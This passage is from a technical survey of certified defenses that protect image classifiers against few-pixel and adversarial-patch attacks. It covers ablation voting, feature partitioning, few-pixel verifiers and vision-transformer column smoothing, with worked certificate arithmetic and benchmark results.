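In general, the attacker does best by raising the weakest of these rivals together. For the top N labels, the condition is that p − Δ exceeds the smallest value of (S_t + Δ)/t for t from 1 to N, where S_t is the combined share of the t weakest among the N strongest rivals. In the example, the smallest value is 17.5%, at t = 2. For N above 1, Jia and colleagues proved tightness only to within one pixel, which is why their title includes the word "almost".

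On ImageNet, 69.2% of the test images had a top-three certificate against 5 changed pixels, compared with 9.0% for the best earlier top-three method, which used Gaussian noise. This guarantee is weaker than the one behind the 60.8% above, because the correct label only has to be among the top three.

### One model for each set of features

Hammoudeh and Lowd replaced random ablations with a fixed division of the input. Their method, feature partition aggregation, splits the features (pixels, or the columns of a table) into T non-overlapping sets, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote. Each feature is used by only one model, so an attacker who changes ρ features can change at most ρ votes.

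Since each changed vote shrinks the lead by at most two, the certified radius for a winner with n₁ votes and a runner-up with n₂ is

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − τ)/2⌋,

where τ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 115 models and a vote of 60 to 33, the radius is 13. The certificate is deterministic.

This simple rule ignores models that voted for a third label. In a run-off, which Hammoudeh and Lowd took from earlier work by Rezaei and colleagues, every model votes between the two leading labels. Suppose ten models vote 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 2 for "fox", and ties go to "cat". The simple rule gives a radius of 1. If both "fox" models rank "cat" above "dog", "cat" wins the second round by 7 to 3. The attacker must overturn that result or keep "cat" out of the second round. If the "dog" models also rank "cat" above "fox", the radius rises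 to 2.

The table compares the median radii with those of random ablation, using the improved certificate. Weather and Ames are tabular datasets. The models predict temperatures to within 3°C on Weather and house prices to within 15% on Ames.

| | Partition, simple vote | Partition, run-off | Random ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| MNIST | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| Weather | 4 | – | 1 |
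| Ames | 3 | – | 1 |

On MNIST, the partition beats ablation only with the run-off. Its largest radii also come with low clean accuracy, 62.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.2% on MNIST. But when Hammoudeh and Lowd chose partitions with the same median radius as ablation, 10 pixels, the partitions had higher clean accuracy than ablation, with 75.0% against 64.7% on CIFAR-10 and 96.1% against 93.1% on MNIST.

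This advantage probably arises because each model in the partition always receives the same pixel positions and can specialize in them, whereas random ablation uses one network for every random selection. The vote arithmetic doesn't explain it. With 115 models, each sees about nine pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, and 13 changed pixels can affect 13 models, or 11.3%. A random ablation that keeps nine pixels would include a changed pixel with probability 10.9%, which is slightly lower because several changed pixels can fall in the same ablation. The choice of positions also matters. Giving each model pixels spaced regularly across the image raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points over a random division.

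Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for 100,000 ablations. Training 115 small networks took about ten times as long as training the single ablation network on the same machine, although a defender with many machines could train them in parallel.

The partition also protects against poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data. Each model receives only its own set of features, both in training and in use. An attacker who changes one pixel position in all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and in the test image therefore affects only one model. In random ablation, the same poisoned pixels could influence the single base network and, through it, every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41.0% of CIFAR-10 test images against changes to any 25 pixel positions, which allows up to 1.25 million changed pixels in the training set.

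The motivating example is a network of sensors in which each sensor supplies one column of the data. An attacker who takes over one sensor can corrupt that column in every training example. Defenses that split up the training examples instead of the features can't help against this attack, because every example is affected. Partitioning the features is weak against an attacker who changes a single pixel per training image, but in a different position each time, because those changes can soon reach every model. The main guarantee also assumes that the attacker leaves the training labels alone.

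### Verifying an ordinary network

Few-pixel verifiers work on one ordinary network and need no vote. For a given image, they try to prove that no change of up to t pixels alters the network's label. A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² possible sets of five pixels, far too many to check separately.

To verify robustness to attacks on t pixels, Calzone, a verifier from 2023, checks blocks of more than t pixels. If the label stays the same whatever values the pixels in a block take, no attack on t pixels within that block can change it. Calzone therefore needs a covering design, a list of blocks such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one of them. For example, the blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six pairs of pixels from 1, 3, 7 and 8. When Calzone can't prove a block safe, it covers that block with smaller ones. It passes blocks of exactly t pixels to an exact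 solver, which either completes the proof or finds a successful attack.

Calzone often failed to finish within five hours for t = 5 pixels. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira et al., 2024) introduced its successor, CoVerD, which allows blocks of different sizes. CoVerD was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five.

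Both verifiers wasted effort by letting every pixel in a block change at once, though the attacker can change only t of them. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) avoids this by counting only the t largest effects. The verifier computes a linear lower bound, as a function of the pixels, on the right label's lead over a rival. Suppose this bound equals 10 on the clean image and the five pixels in a block can lower it by at most 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. If all five change, it can fall to −1 and the proof fails. If only two can change, it can't fall below 10 − 4 − 3 = 3, and the proof succeeds. Chiang and colleagues had used a similar sum of the largest effects, but only in the first layer. With the new bound, CoVerD ran between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests.

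*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of cases further by fixing only some of the attacked pixels. For a five-pixel attack on MNIST, fixing one pixel and leaving the other four free means that 784 checks cover all 2.4 × 10¹² choices. Each check is easier than the original problem, because most pixels have little effect and fixing one of them leaves the attacker only four others. If a check fails, FocusBranch fixes another pixel. For five-pixel attacks, it verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for CoVerD with the 2025 bound. The average times were 75 and 151 seconds.

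These percentages are shares of selected cases, so they aren't comparable with certified accuracy on a test set. A verifier lets the network keep its normal clean accuracy and classify an image in a single pass. But a five-pixel attack is small compared with the median radius of 12 that feature partition aggregation reached on MNIST, with about 3 milliseconds of computation per image.

### Using the structure of the data

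*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2024) starts from the idea that natural images of one class occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. Its classifier, Box-NN, represents each class by a set of boxes, each defined by a range of allowed values for every pixel. Box-NN measures the distance from an image to a box by counting the pixels outside their allowed ranges, and gives the image the label of the nearest box.

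Changing one pixel changes each of these distances by at most 1, so the lead of the nearest box over the nearest box of another class can shrink by at most 2 per pixel. Half the lead gives a certificate, as with votes. No sampling is necessary. Pal and colleagues reported better certificates than earlier methods on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Classes of photographs are harder to describe with boxes because the same object can appear in many positions and colours.

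The image experiments with partitions, verifiers and boxes all used pictures of at most 32 by 32 pixels. On ImageNet, random ablation still has the strongest sparse certificates among these methods, certifying 60.8% of images against five changed pixels. Feature partition aggregation could in principle compete there. A radius of 16 pixels requires a lead of 32 votes, so 50 models, each given about 1,000 pixels, would have to split at least 41 to 9. The obstacle is training 50 ImageNet models, each of which would have to recognize photographs from 2% of their pixels.

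## Keeping one column or block against patches

Random ablation does not use the shape of a patch, so it certifies few images against patch attacks. Against a 5 by 5 patch, it certified at most 13.3% of images on CIFAR-10 and 7.6% on MNIST, and the classifier behind the MNIST result labelled only 32% of clean digits correctly. Levine and Feizi certified many more images by keeping one connected region in each ablation, either a square block or a full-height column.

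### Why connected pixels help

In their example, the image is 8 by 8 pixels, the patch is 3 by 3, and each ablation keeps four pixels. If the four pixels are scattered at random, an ablation includes at least one attacked pixel with probability 1 − C(55, 4)/C(64, 4) = 0.463. If they form a 2 by 2 block, there are 64 possible blocks, counting those that wrap around the edges. Sixteen of them overlap the patch, so the probability is 0.25.

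Both kinds of ablation include the same number of attacked pixels on average, 4 × 9/64 or about 0.56. When the kept pixels are scattered, 46% of ablations include at least one attacked pixel, and those include about 1.2 on average. When they form a block, only 25% do, and those include 2.25 on average. In the proof, an ablation counts as lost once it includes one attacked pixel, so any more in the same ablation do the defender no further harm.

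The difference is larger at realistic sizes. A column four pixels wide keeps 128 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, and a 5 by 5 patch touches a quarter of such columns. If the defender kept 128 pixels at random instead, 97% of the ablations would include at least one attacked pixel.

### Counting the ablations that a patch can touch

Suppose the patch is m pixels wide and covers the horizontal positions i to i + m − 1. A kept column of width b that starts at position x covers x to x + b − 1. The two overlap when x is at least i − b + 1 and at most i + m − 1, which leaves m + b − 1 possible values of x. Columns wrap around the edge of the image, so an image of width w has exactly w of them, and the count is the same wherever the attacker puts the patch. A block must overlap the patch both horizontally and vertically, which squares the number. The hit counts are therefore

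H = m + b − 1 for columns and H = (m + b − 1)² for blocks.

As before, the winner's lead must exceed 2H, or equal it where the tie rule favours the winner. One NeurIPS reviewer of Levine and Feizi's paper objected that both theorems are "simple counting arguments", while another thought the simplicity might be an advantage.

Levine and Feizi used columns 25 pixels wide on 299 by 299 images in their ImageNet experiment. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) report that this network receives a region of 25 by 299 pixels. Salman and colleagues used 19-pixel columns on 224 by 224 images, which is almost the same proportion. Zhou and colleagues still use the 19-pixel width for the voting defense they compare with *MRCert*.

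| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 224 pixels | ImageNet, 299 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch, m | 5 | 32 | 42 |
| Column width, b | 4 | 19 | 25 |
| Columns the patch can touch, H | 8 of 32 | 50 of 224 | 66 of 299 |
| Lead must exceed | 16 | 100 | 132 |
| Largest patch a unanimous vote can certify | 12 × 12 | 93 × 93 | 125 × 125 |

The last row follows from the same inequality. If all 224 columns agree, the lead is 224, and the certificate holds when 2(m + 18) < 224, which is true up to m = 93. A patch of that size has 8,649 pixels and covers 17% of the image, whereas random ablation with k = 1,000 could certify at most 34 pixels.

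The votes don't depend on m, so a single count gives the guarantee for every patch size. If the winning class leads by 21 votes on a CIFAR-10 image, the certificate covers all patches up to 7 by 7. The column width that Levine and Feizi found best on CIFAR-10 also seemed not to depend on patch size, so a defender can train one network without knowing exactly how large the patch will be. For columns, H depends only on the patch's width. According to *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, a strip 24 pixels wide and one pixel high reduces the certified accuracy of column smoothing on CIFAR-10 almost to zero.

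Xiang and colleagues point out that the 2H rule does not account for where the votes are, although the affected columns are always adjacent. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image gets 23 votes for "cat" and 9 for "dog", and the "dog" votes come from every fourth column plus one more. The lead is 14, so the rule gives no certificate. But any eight adjacent columns include at least two that already vote "dog", so the attacker can change at most six "cat" votes, and "cat" still wins by 17 to 15.

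### What exact counting gains

Levine and Feizi separately measured the effects of exact counting and of a change in the voting rule. The table gives certified accuracy against 5 by 5 patches on validation images, with the best column width for each method in brackets.

| | Sampled votes | Exact votes, one per column | Exact votes with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.4% (6) | 57.4% (4) | 58.1% (4) |
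| MNIST | 16.3% (6) | 22.2% (6) | 53.2% (2) |

The sampled version estimates the winner's share from 10,000 random columns and applies the majority rule, as in random ablation. Sampling error can explain very little of the seven-point gain from exact counting on CIFAR-10, because the sampled test certifies nearly the same images as an exact count would under the majority rule. With columns of width 4, that rule requires more than 24 of the 32 columns, so the winner needs at least 25, or 78.1%. An observed share of about 75.7% is enough for a certificate, and a label with 25 columns will almost always exceed that.

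Most of the gain must come from comparing the winner with its actual rivals, and the results at other widths support this. Exact counting raised certified accuracy from 38.2% to 50.9% with columns one pixel wide, but only from 43.3% to 45.9% with columns 11 pixels wide. Narrow columns contain less information, so their votes probably scatter over more labels, which is when the majority rule is most wasteful.

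### Letting a column abstain

The change in the voting rule lets a column vote for several labels or abstain. For each column, the network gives every label a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. The column votes for every label whose score reaches a threshold θ. At θ = 0.3, which worked best on both datasets, a column can vote for up to three labels.

The certificate still holds because each column adds either 0 or 1 to each label's count, so an attack on H columns can't change any count by more than H. Unlike this proof, the majority rule requires the votes to add up to the number of columns. If every column votes exactly once and the winner has votes from 80% of the columns, no rival can have votes from more than 20%. If columns can vote for several labels, a rival could also have votes from 80% of them, so the defender has to count the rival's votes too.

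Abstention made a very large difference on MNIST. Most of a digit image is black, and an empty column from a "1" looks exactly like an empty column from a "7". A network that must choose a label gives all these columns the same one, so that label gets many votes on every image, whatever the digit. With columns of width 2, the lead must exceed 12. If 16 columns vote for the right digit, 2 vote for a wrong one and 10 are empty, the lead is at most 6 when the empty columns all vote for one wrong digit. When they abstain, the lead is at least 14, which is enough for a certificate.

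At this width, the threshold raised certified accuracy from 19.2% to 53.2% and clean accuracy from 72.8% to 96.8%, so the forced votes had also made the classifier wrong on many clean digits. The problem was most extreme for very small blocks. Without a threshold, blocks of 1 by 1, 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 pixels all had clean and certified accuracies of 10.8%, probably because the label for a black block won every vote. The classifier would then give every image the same label, which is correct for about a tenth of them, and no patch could change it.

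A strip of a photograph is rarely empty, and on CIFAR-10 the threshold added only 0.7 points for columns, which may be noise. For blocks, the best result was slightly higher without a threshold. Levine and Feizi also hoped that multiple votes would help when there are many classes, because the right label might often be among a column's top few but not first. On ImageNet they tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4, and certified accuracy on the validation images ranged from 12.0% at 0.1 to 14.5% at 0.2. They did not report an ImageNet result with one vote per column, so it isn't clear how much multiple votes helped there.

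### Column width and test results

Levine and Feizi trained the base classifier on columns of the same width as in testing, with a new random position for each batch of training images. The next table shows the effect of column width for 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, with θ = 0.3.

| Column width, b | Lead must exceed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
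| 2 | 12 | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 6 | 20 | 87.9% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

At a width of 11, only a nearly unanimous vote gets a certificate, yet 45.1% of the images had one. At 12, even a unanimous vote would get one only if the tie rule allowed it. Certified accuracy peaks at a width of 4, but the peak is quite flat, so the defender can choose a larger width to improve clean accuracy. Going from 4 to 8 lowers certified accuracy by about 5 points and raises clean accuracy by almost 7.

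Levine and Feizi then tested the best settings on separate images and compared them with the interval bounds of Chiang and colleagues.

| | Columns, clean | Columns, certified | Interval bounds, clean | Interval bounds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 5 patch | 96.5% | 52.4% | 92.0% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 patch | 83.8% | 57.6% | 47.8% | 30.3% |
| ImageNet, 42 × 42 patch | 44.6% | 13.9% | – | – |

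As with sparse attacks, interval bounds certified more images on MNIST, and voting did much better on CIFAR-10. Training with columns was also faster, taking 2.5 hours for CIFAR-10 compared with 15.4 for interval bounds on the same model of graphics card.

Levine and Feizi also attacked the column classifier with actual patches on 500 CIFAR-10 test images. Vote counts have no useful gradient, so the attack used the gradient of the network's average score over all columns and checked the real vote after each step. Each image got 80 random starts of 150 steps each. The defended classifier was much more robust than an undefended one, and its accuracy never fell below the certified level, as the proof guarantees.

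The ImageNet result was the first patch certificate on that dataset, but it was weak. Clean accuracy was more than 30 points below that of an undefended ResNet-50. Fewer than a third of the correctly classified images had a certificate, compared with more than two thirds on CIFAR-10. One conference reviewer thought the loss of accuracy made the method impractical. Levine and Feizi noted that the certified accuracy of 13.9% was about the accuracy gradient smoothing retained under an attack adapted to it, though accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on gradient smoothing's robustness.

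Part of the weakness came from the training. Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 on smaller images, and the network severely overfitted the ablated training images. They therefore started from a network already trained on whole images and stopped training early, which gave 51.5% clean accuracy and 18.3% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image. Training and testing with 37-pixel columns instead of 19-pixel ones raised certified accuracy to about 27%, even though the patch can then touch 68 of the 224 columns. Levine and Feizi had tried only one column width on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues also replaced the NULL encoding with plain zeros and still reproduced the earlier results.

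### Columns, rows and blocks

Against 5 by 5 patches, columns certified more images than blocks on both small datasets. This compares the best validation result for each shape over all the widths and thresholds that Levine and Feizi tried.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Rows | 45.3% | – |
| Blocks | 44.0% | 56.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the best column keeps 128 pixels and the best block, 12 by 12, keeps 144. The patch can touch a quarter of the positions in both cases, 8 of the 32 columns and 256 of the 1,024 blocks, so neither the number of pixels nor the hit count explains the difference. The block classifier had slightly higher clean accuracy, 86.4% against 84.0%, so the right label must have won more often but by too small a margin to certify. A plausible reason is that a column crosses the full height of the image and usually includes some part of the object,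 while a block in a corner may contain only background.

Salman and colleagues also found that columns did better than blocks on ImageNet, using classifiers fast enough to make blocks practical. Blocks of 75 by 75 pixels keep more of the image than columns 19 pixels wide, and a 32 by 32 patch touches about 22% of the ablations in either case. But even with the best settings for blocks, certified accuracy was up to 5 points lower than with columns.

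The advantage of columns over blocks depends on the voting rule. On MNIST without a threshold, the best blocks certified 35.3% of images and the best columns only 22.2%. The result for rows is from MNIST alone, so there is little evidence on whether columns are better than rows for photographs.

Levine and Feizi also tried keeping several small regions at once, so that the network's input includes different parts of the digit. They divided the MNIST image into a 7 by 7 grid of blocks, each 4 pixels wide, and used every pair of blocks as an ablation. A 5 by 5 patch always overlaps exactly four blocks. Of the C(49, 2) = 1,176 pairs, C(45, 2) = 990 avoid those four, so the patch touches 186 pairs, or 16%. Keeping two blocks certified 43.4% of images, almost as many as the best single block. Keeping three certified 41.4%, and keeping four certified 38.3%.

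Keeping several columns did much worse than keeping one. Two one-pixel columns certified 39.2% of images, and three certified 9.4%. A 5 by 5 patch touches 33% of all pairs of columns and 46% of all sets of three, so with three columns the winning class must lead the runner-up by more than 92% of the ablations.

### The cost of a vote

The same votes give both the prediction and the certificate, so certification needs no extra passes through the network. Levine and Feizi measured the following times on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

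| | Passes per image | GPU time per image |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, columns | 28 | 0.0013 seconds |
| MNIST, blocks | 784 | 0.0096 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, columns | 32 | 0.0062 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, blocks | 1,024 | 0.17 seconds |
| ImageNet, columns | 299 | 2.49 seconds |

"(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks" does not test blocks on ImageNet. A 299-by-299-pixel picture has 89,401 possible blocks, and labelling all of them would take about 12 minutes per picture at the speed the paper reports for columns.

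On ImageNet, even columns are slow compared with an ordinary classifier. Xiang and colleagues measured 388 milliseconds per picture for the column defense with a ResNet-50 and 11.8 for a plain ResNet-50, a factor of 33. Salman and colleagues, also using a ResNet-50 for both, found a factor of 223 when they processed 1,024 pictures at a time on a faster graphics card. The smaller factor probably arises because a single picture leaves most of a card idle, so large batches speed up the plain network more than the column defense, which already processes hundreds of ablations per picture. With large batches, the slowdown is almost exactly the number of columns, 224, because the ResNet-50 needs as much computation for an ablation that is more than 90% empty as for a whole photograph.

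## Vision transformers as the classifier of ablated images

A vision transformer can skip the empty part of an ablated image, and it has also proved more accurate than a ResNet at classifying the rest. Salman and colleagues used both properties by replacing Levine and Feizi's ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, while keeping the column vote and its certificate. On ImageNet, their largest model certified 38.3% of images against a 32 by 32 patch, with 69.3% clean accuracy. The original column defense had certified about 14%, with about 45% clean accuracy.

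### Tokens and self-attention

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, usually of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 squares. A learned matrix turns the pixel values of each square into a token, a vector of several hundred numbers. The network then adds to each token a second vector that depends on the square's position. Without this second vector, shuffling the squares would not change the answer, because the later layers treat the tokens as an unordered set. One extra token, which belongs to no square, gathers the information for the final classification.

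The layers that follow alternate between self-attention and fully connected operations. In self-attention, each token computes a weight for every token in the set and takes a weighted average of their contents. The fully connected operations transform each token separately. Because the attention weights depend on what the tokens contain, the network can learn to give empty squares a weight close to zero. A token at the top of a kept column can also use information from one at the bottom as early as the first layer.

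A convolutional network such as a ResNet combines each pixel with its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. It therefore processes the empty area in the same way as the rest of the image, and near the edges of the visible column it mixes real pixels with zeros. It combines information from the top and bottom of the column only after many layers. A ResNet also averages its last layer over the whole image, so for a narrow column much of that average may come from positions with little content.

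Salman and colleagues offer the contrast between local convolution and global attention only as an intuition for why transformers do better. In *ViP*, a later defense built on the same vote, Li, Zhang and Xie write that the reason "remains unclear". Skipping empty tokens can't explain the transformer's advantage in accuracy, because its accuracy on ablations hardly changed in an experiment where it had to process those tokens as well.

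The certificate assumes that any network misclassifies every ablation the patch touches, so a transformer helps only by classifying more of the other ablations correctly. Transformers have no special resistance to patches. In the conference version of their paper, Salman and colleagues show that simple patch attacks easily break ordinary transformers and convolutional networks alike.

### From an ablation to a vote

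To classify one ablation, the defender sets every pixel outside the column to zero. The network then cuts the ablated image into squares, turns them into tokens and adds the position vectors. Next, it discards each token whose square lies entirely outside the column. The layers process the remaining tokens and return one label, which is the ablation's vote. After collecting all the votes, the defender compares the winning label's lead with 2H as before.

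The network has to add the position vectors before it discards tokens, so that a token from the right edge still carries its position when most of the others are gone. The pixels outside the column have to be set to zero before the network divides the image into squares, because a 19-pixel column can't line up with a 16-pixel grid. For example, a column covering horizontal positions 10 to 28 touches two columns of squares, which together cover positions 0 to 31. If the network received those squares with their original pixels, an adversarial patch at positions 0 to 9 could change the vote without touching the 19-pixel column, and the hit count would be too low.

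Discarding tokens also removes most of the need for a NULL value, because a missing token can't be confused with a black square. Only the squares at the column's edges still contain zeros next to real pixels.

A 19-pixel column touches two columns of squares, or three if it starts on one of the last two pixels of a square. So of the 224 possible columns in an ImageNet picture, 196 leave 28 tokens each, and the other 28 columns leave 42 tokens each. The average is just under 30 tokens, out of 196 for the whole picture.

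### What the missing tokens save

For N tokens of d numbers each, self-attention takes computation proportional to N²d, because every token needs a weight for every other. The fully connected operations take computation proportional to Nd². In an image of h by w pixels with p by p squares, a column of width b leaves about hb/p² tokens. If the defender uses only every s-th column, there are about w/s ablations, and the computation for the whole vote is proportional to

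(w/s) × [(hb/p²)² d + (hb/p²) d²].

Compared with processing the full ablated images, the first term in the brackets shrinks by a factor of w²/b² and the second by w/b. At 224 by 224 pixels the second term dominates, because the number of tokens is small relative to d. In *PatchDropout*, Liu, Matsoukas and colleagues (2022) confirmed this for a method that discards random tokens to make training more efficient. Keeping 20% of the tokens took 20% of the computation, and keeping 10% took 10%. After training on a random 20% of the tokens, their network lost only about 3 points of accuracy on ImageNet, although they tested it on whole images, not ablated ones.

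For a 19-pixel column, hb/p² gives 16.6 tokens, which is too low because it ignores the partly filled squares. With 28 tokens, the network does a seventh of the usual work per ablation, so 224 ablations should take about 32 times as long as one ordinary pass. In the measurements, ViT-B, the largest transformer in the comparison, took 0.95 seconds to classify 1,024 whole pictures and 31.5 seconds, or 33 times as long, to run the column vote on them.

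The time rises in steps as the column gets wider, because the network processes a whole square even if the column covers only part of it. The table gives the time in seconds for 1,024 ImageNet images. ViT-T and ViT-S are smaller versions of the same network.

| Column width | Columns of squares touched | ViT-T | ViT-S | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2 or 3 | 6.8 | 14.0 | 31.5 |
| 25 | 2 or 3 | 6.8 | 20.6 | 31.5 |
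| 37 | 3 or 4 | 12.6 | 20.6 | 58.7 |

Widening the columns from 19 to 25 pixels did not slow ViT-T or ViT-B, but it made ViT-S slower by almost half. The number of squares depends only on the column, so the three networks should slow down at the same widths. Each timing probably used columns in a single position, and a 25-pixel column touched two columns of squares in the position used for some networks and three in the position used for others. Averaged over all positions, columns of 19, 25 and 37 pixels touch 2.1, 2.5 and 3.25 columns of squares. A full vote with 37-pixel columns should therefore take about 1.5 times as long as one with 19-pixel columns, although the ViT-B times suggest nearly twice as long.

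With 19-pixel columns, the vote was 10.7 times as fast with ViT-S as with a ResNet-50 of similar size. Part of this gap arises because the ResNet processed the full, mostly empty image each time. A convolutional network could in principle run on the cropped column alone, which would save much of its computation too but lose the column's position in the image.

### Transformers and ResNets on the same columns

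Salman and colleagues ran the defense with three transformers and three convolutional networks of roughly matching sizes to find out how much the transformer contributed. The columns were 19 pixels wide on ImageNet and 4 on CIFAR-10. They started with published versions of all six networks, pretrained on whole ImageNet images, and trained them on columns for 30 epochs.

These networks expect 224 by 224 pixels, so Salman and colleagues enlarged each CIFAR-10 image by replacing every pixel with a 7 by 7 square of copies. The patch and the certificate still refer to the original 32 by 32 image. The last two columns of the table give certified accuracy against 32 by 32 patches on ImageNet and 4 by 4 patches on CIFAR-10.

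| | Parameters | ImageNet, clean, no defense | ImageNet, clean, defended | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 69.8% | 50.6% | 19.8% | 54.2% |
| ViT-T | 5 million | 72.0% | 52.3% | 22.9% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% | 59.0% |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 79.7% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 63.8% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 million | 78.9% | 61.4% | 28.1% | 62.0% |
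| ViT-B | 86 million | 81.7% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 67.6% |

The transformer certified more images in every pair, even though it was always the smaller network. The most striking gap, 13 points between ViT-S and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, exaggerates the transformer's advantage. The ResNet-50 certified fewer images than the ResNet-18, which has less than half as many parameters, so the training probably suited the ResNet-50 badly. Choosing the best training width for each network narrows the gap to about 6 points, because ViT-S gains only 1.3 points while the ResNet-50 rises to 27% with 37-pixel columns.

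The ResNet-50 improved because it trained on wider columns as well as voting with them. A ResNet-50 trained on 19-pixel columns certified only 19.0% of images when it voted with 37-pixel ones. ViT-S certified 30.7% with the same widths, about 2 points below its best result. A defender using a transformer can therefore train on narrow columns, which is faster, and choose the voting width afterwards.

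ViT-S was also 3.6 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on whole images, so some of its lead may come from a better starting point. Wide ResNet-101-2 is a closer match, with 78.9% accuracy on whole images against 79.7% for ViT-S. ViT-S still certified 3.5 points more images on ImageNet than Wide ResNet-101-2 and had 2 points more clean accuracy, with about a sixth of the parameters. Wider training columns might have helped the Wide ResNet as well.

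In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 before adding their own improvements. ViT-B certified 70.8% of images against 4 by 4 patches, 10 points more than a convolutional network of about the same size. But their ViT-S certified only 51.8%, 12 points less than Salman and colleagues' ViT-S and also less than the original column defense. Transformers seem to have an advantage on ablated images, but training details can matter as much as the choice of network.

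### Wider columns at little cost

Because voting took less computation, Salman and colleagues could test several column widths on ImageNet. They used networks trained on 19-pixel columns and changed the width for the vote. The table gives the results for ViT-B.

| Column width | Lead must exceed, 2% patch | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
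| 19 | 100 of 224 | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| 25 | 112 of 224 | 71.1% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| 37 | 136 of 224 | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% |

With 37-pixel columns, the winning class needs a lead of more than 60% of the votes instead of 45%, but the individual votes are accurate enough to make up for it. Certified accuracy stays almost the same, and clean accuracy rises by 4 points to 73.2%. Salman and colleagues point out that this is only 3 points below an ordinary ResNet-50, but the same ViT-B gets 81.7% without the defense, so the defense lowers its accuracy by 8.5 points.

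They contrast this with CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy falls steeply once columns are wider than 4 pixels. Part of the contrast may come from the range of widths. The ImageNet columns in the table cover 8% to 17% of the picture, which corresponds to about 3 to 5 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image. Those widths lie around the flat top of Levine and Feizi's curve, which falls steeply at 8 to 11 pixels, the equivalent of 56 to 77 pixels on ImageNet.

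At any column width, this defense is poorly suited to some images. If the feature that identifies an object occupies only a small region, most columns don't contain it. Salman and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method.

### Voting with every tenth column

Neighbouring columns overlap almost completely, so their votes are largely redundant. With a stride of s, the defender uses only the columns that start at positions 0, s, 2s and so on. A stride of 10 reduces the 224 ablations to about 22. For ViT-B with 19-pixel columns, this lowers clean accuracy from 69.3% to 68.3% and cuts the time for 1,024 images from 31.5 to about 3.2 seconds, a little over three times as long as an ordinary ViT-B takes. The strided times are exactly the full times divided by s, so Salman and colleagues probably calculated them rather than measured them.

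The hit count also changes. A column overlaps the patch at m + b − 1 consecutive starting positions, of which at most ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉ can be multiples of s (the brackets mean rounding up), so this is the new hit count. The appendix of the 2021 preprint instead gives ⌈(m + s − 1)/s⌉. This must be a slip, because at a stride of 1 it gives m, whereas the correct hit count for the full set is m + b − 1.

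The published ViT-B results show that the experiments used the correct formula. The next table is for image columns 19 pixels wide, and its last two columns give certified accuracy.

| Patch | Hit count as printed, stride 10 | Correct hit count, stride 10 | Stride 10 | All columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 × 23 (1%) | 4 | 5 | 36.9% | 43.8% |
| 32 × 32 (2%) | 5 | 5 | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| 39 × 39 (3%) | 5 | 6 | 31.4% | 34.3% |

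The certified accuracies for 1% and 2% patches are identical because both patches can touch five columns, so the same threshold applies to the same votes. With the printed formula, the 2% and 3% results would have been identical instead. That formula leaves out one of the columns that a 1% or 3% patch can touch, so using it to certify images would produce some false certificates.

Rounding also explains why the stride lowers certified accuracy much more for some patch sizes than for others. For a 32-pixel patch, m + b − 1 is 50, which is divisible by 10. The patch touches about 22% of the columns with or without the stride, and certified accuracy falls by only 1.4 points. For a 23-pixel patch, m + b − 1 is 41, and rounding up to five columns raises the share from 18% to about 22%, so certified accuracy falls by 7 points. A longer stride can therefore give better certificates than a shorter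 one if it requires less rounding up for the given patch and column sizes.

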